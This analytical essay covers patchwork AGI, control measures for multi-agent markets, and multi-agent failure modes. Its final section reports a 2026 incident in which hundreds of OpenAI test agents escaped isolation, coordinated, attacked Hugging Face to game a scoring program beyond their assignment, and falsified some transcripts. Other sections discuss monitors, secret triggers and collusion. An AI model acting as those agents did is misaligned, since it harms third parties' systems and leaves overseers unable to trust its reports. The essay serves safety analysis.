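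The cost argument therefore still explains why there will be many agents. But it is a much weaker reason to expect general ability to appear first in a network, since people with the hardest and most valuable tasks can afford the best model.

### Whether the agents can work together

Agents also need a way to find and use one another's skills. Two standards now help with this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to tools and data sources, and Google Cloud's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

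It is less certain how quickly specialised agents will combine into a network with general capability. When companies adopted electricity and information technology, they first had to spend money on reorganisation, and measured productivity fell before it rose. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. If standards make it nearly free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

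This is the strongest of the three premises because the standards already exist. But a standard way to send a message doesn't ensure that the recipient understands it as the sender intended.

### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

An AGI that emerged from a network of agents might have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that observers look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general. They propose three measurements: how complex a task the most capable groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents settle into a stable, closely connected cluster, which they call an "intelligence core".

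A network should be compared with individual members that have the same computation and tools. Suppose a network solves 60 of 100 hard tasks and its best member solves 40, but the network uses 50 times as much computation. If the best member solves 58 when given equal computation and tools, the network's advantage falls from 20 tasks to two.

A stable cluster of agents is weak evidence of general ability on its own, because a payroll agent and an accounting agent might exchange messages all day without producing any new ability. Agents can also copy themselves or create helpers, which makes it harder to tell whether a cluster has persisted. Tomašev and colleagues accept that general ability may grow gradually, in which case observers would need to watch the trend instead of waiting for a threshold.

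The network may also include people. If the agents set the goals and hire humans only for narrow expert work or physical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense. A test of the software agents alone would underestimate what such a network can do.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose to have agents trade services in controlled markets with four layers of protection:

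- **Market design.** The market separates agents from the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure, and monitors every permitted connection. Each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic limits slow or stop trading between agents when activity becomes abnormal.
- **Safety of each agent.** Before an agent can join, it must meet standards for resisting manipulation, following its instructions and stopping on command.
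- **Monitoring.** Human overseers and automated tools look for collusion, sudden jumps in ability and the formation of intelligence cores. They keep some triggers secret so that agents can't stay just below them.
- **Regulation.** Laws assign liability for what groups of agents do, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and authorities stop any group from gaining too much power or computation.

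One of the market rules would require agents to pay a deposit before doing high-stakes work. An agent would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found its actions malicious or negligent. If misconduct earns $1,000 and the overseer catches one case in five, the deposit must exceed $5,000 to make misconduct unprofitable. Deposits could work for ordinary fraud, but few owners could pay one large enough to cover a catastrophe.

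Tomašev and colleagues say that the four layers will be robust together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten and the failures are independent, all four will miss the same event only one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each layer's misses come from a weakness that all four share, that rises to about one in 100. The agents, the monitors and the overseer could share such a weakness if they all ran on the same model.

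It is also hard to keep agents separate from the outside world, because they are useful mainly when they can affect it. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem". They suggest having people approve important actions, but acknowledge that a capable network could produce more requests than people can check. Careful agents may also be slower and more expensive, so customers might choose careless ones unless safety certificates command a higher price.

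Tomašev and colleagues see one advantage of a network of agents over a single AGI. Overseers could regulate visible exchanges between agents, which may be easier than understanding what happens inside one large model. This is plausible for a market with a single operator who records every exchange. Nobody has such a record on the open internet, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures they propose don't exist yet. A central operator also creates a new danger, because a company or the network itself might take control of it and switch off the safeguards.

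### The most capable model as the worst case

A critic could accept that networks matter and still argue that regulators should focus on the most capable single model. If that model can perform every step of a dangerous task, no network is needed. If it can't, a network would probably still depend on it for the hardest steps and use cheaper agents for the routine work.

Expert opinion gives this view some support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments added no new safeguards. They estimated 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%. The experts held developers of general-purpose models and governments most responsible for addressing such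 risks, and several argued that measures are most effective near the source.

The survey doesn't settle the argument, because its definition of dangerous capabilities covers AI systems in general, not just single models. Its estimates also can't be added up. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. The survey didn't collect estimates of this combined probability.

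A network that includes the most capable model can do at least as much as that model alone, so the model's ability is a lower limit on the worst case. The critic has to show that the other agents add little. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Jones and colleagues showing that people can misuse models in combination even when each model appears safe on its own. A good compromise would be to test the most capable model with realistic tools and with other agents, including many copies of itself.

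### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A group can also do harm without becoming more capable than its members. Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. Two dispatch agents might each assume that the other has sent an ambulance. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two hospitals' agents bid against each other for the last doses of a drug. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Pricing algorithms, for example, can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

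Making each agent faithful to its owner doesn't prevent conflict, because the owners may want incompatible things. Both hospitals' agents are doing what their owners asked. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make failures more likely, such as private information, feedback loops and difficulty making credible promises. The factor closest to patchwork AGI is "emergent agency", in which harmless parts combine into a system with new goals or capabilities.

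Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion even for a single organisation that controls all its agents. In their words, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They describe six ways such a group can fail, each with an invented example:

| Failure | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | One agent's mistake becomes another's input | An agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and others order materials and trucks for 105,000 |
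| Poor communication | Agents interpret a message differently | An engineering agent calls a damaged substation "stable", so a publicity agent tells residents to use power normally, which overloads it |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on one model share a blind spot | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors | A planning group adopts the first agent's social media plan and ignores better sales channels |
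| Deficient theory of mind | Agents don't allow for what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price and ends the surge |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue goals that clash | An inventory agent splits its orders to avoid another agent's $10,000 approval limit |

Testing agents separately can miss problems caused by their combined actions. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 games consoles at $100 each, and demand is forecast to rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders 400, which is correct if the price stays the same. The pricing agent raises the price by 250% to $350, which might be sensible if there were few consoles to sell. If only 50 people buy at that price, the shop has 350 consoles left over. A tester who held the price constant for the inventory agent and the stock constant for the pricing agent would approve both.

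The approval limit fails in a similar way. Each order of $9,999 is within the rules, but an agent can place ten of them and spend $99,990 without review. A limit on individual actions has little effect if an agent can divide a large action into small ones.

Reid and colleagues focus on unreliable agents, not deceptive ones, and leave each organisation to assess how severe failures would be. Their categories are therefore useful as a checklist for designing tests, but they don't measure how often groups of agents fail in practice. Networks with many owners are outside their report's scope and would probably be harder to test, because no single organisation could inspect or reconfigure all the agents.

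### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws and had meant to isolate them from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

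Because of a mistake, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. They looked for a way to make the automatic scoring program pass them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Even so, of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

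The agents also organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, while other agents passed work further down. Some agents ran experiments that might help the rest, at the risk of failing their own tasks. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This resembles the main sign of patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe, although METR says more experiments would be needed to know how difficult the milestones were.

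The group was also an example of failed coordination. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce answers that the scoring program would have accepted. But they assumed the program would also check how they had obtained those answers, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented. They did not find the general method they were looking for during the period METR studied.

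The incident gives some support to concentrating on the most capable models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the main driver was a highly capable internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. Testing that model alone on impossible tasks might have revealed that it would cheat, but only a test with many agents could have shown how they would organise.

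CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. But if 100 times as many agents were in similar situations, a hundredfold drop would leave the expected number of attempts unchanged.

Several of the defences that Tomašev and colleagues propose would have been relevant. Isolation failed because the agents had access to a shared service. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications by the agents, so the records were not fully reliable. Monitoring should have been easier than in a market where agents exchange millions of legitimate messages, because these agents weren't supposed to communicate at all and any message between them was a warning.

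The incident is weak evidence about heterogeneous systems. All the agents came from one laboratory, worked on the same kind of test and shared an interest in fooling the same scoring program. They also divided the work largely by circumstance. For example, agents with little budget left were asked to take the greatest risks. A patchwork AGI would need agents with different skills, and often different owners, to cooperate. Researchers could test this more directly by connecting agents from several developers and comparing the group with its strongest member working alone with the same tools and budget.
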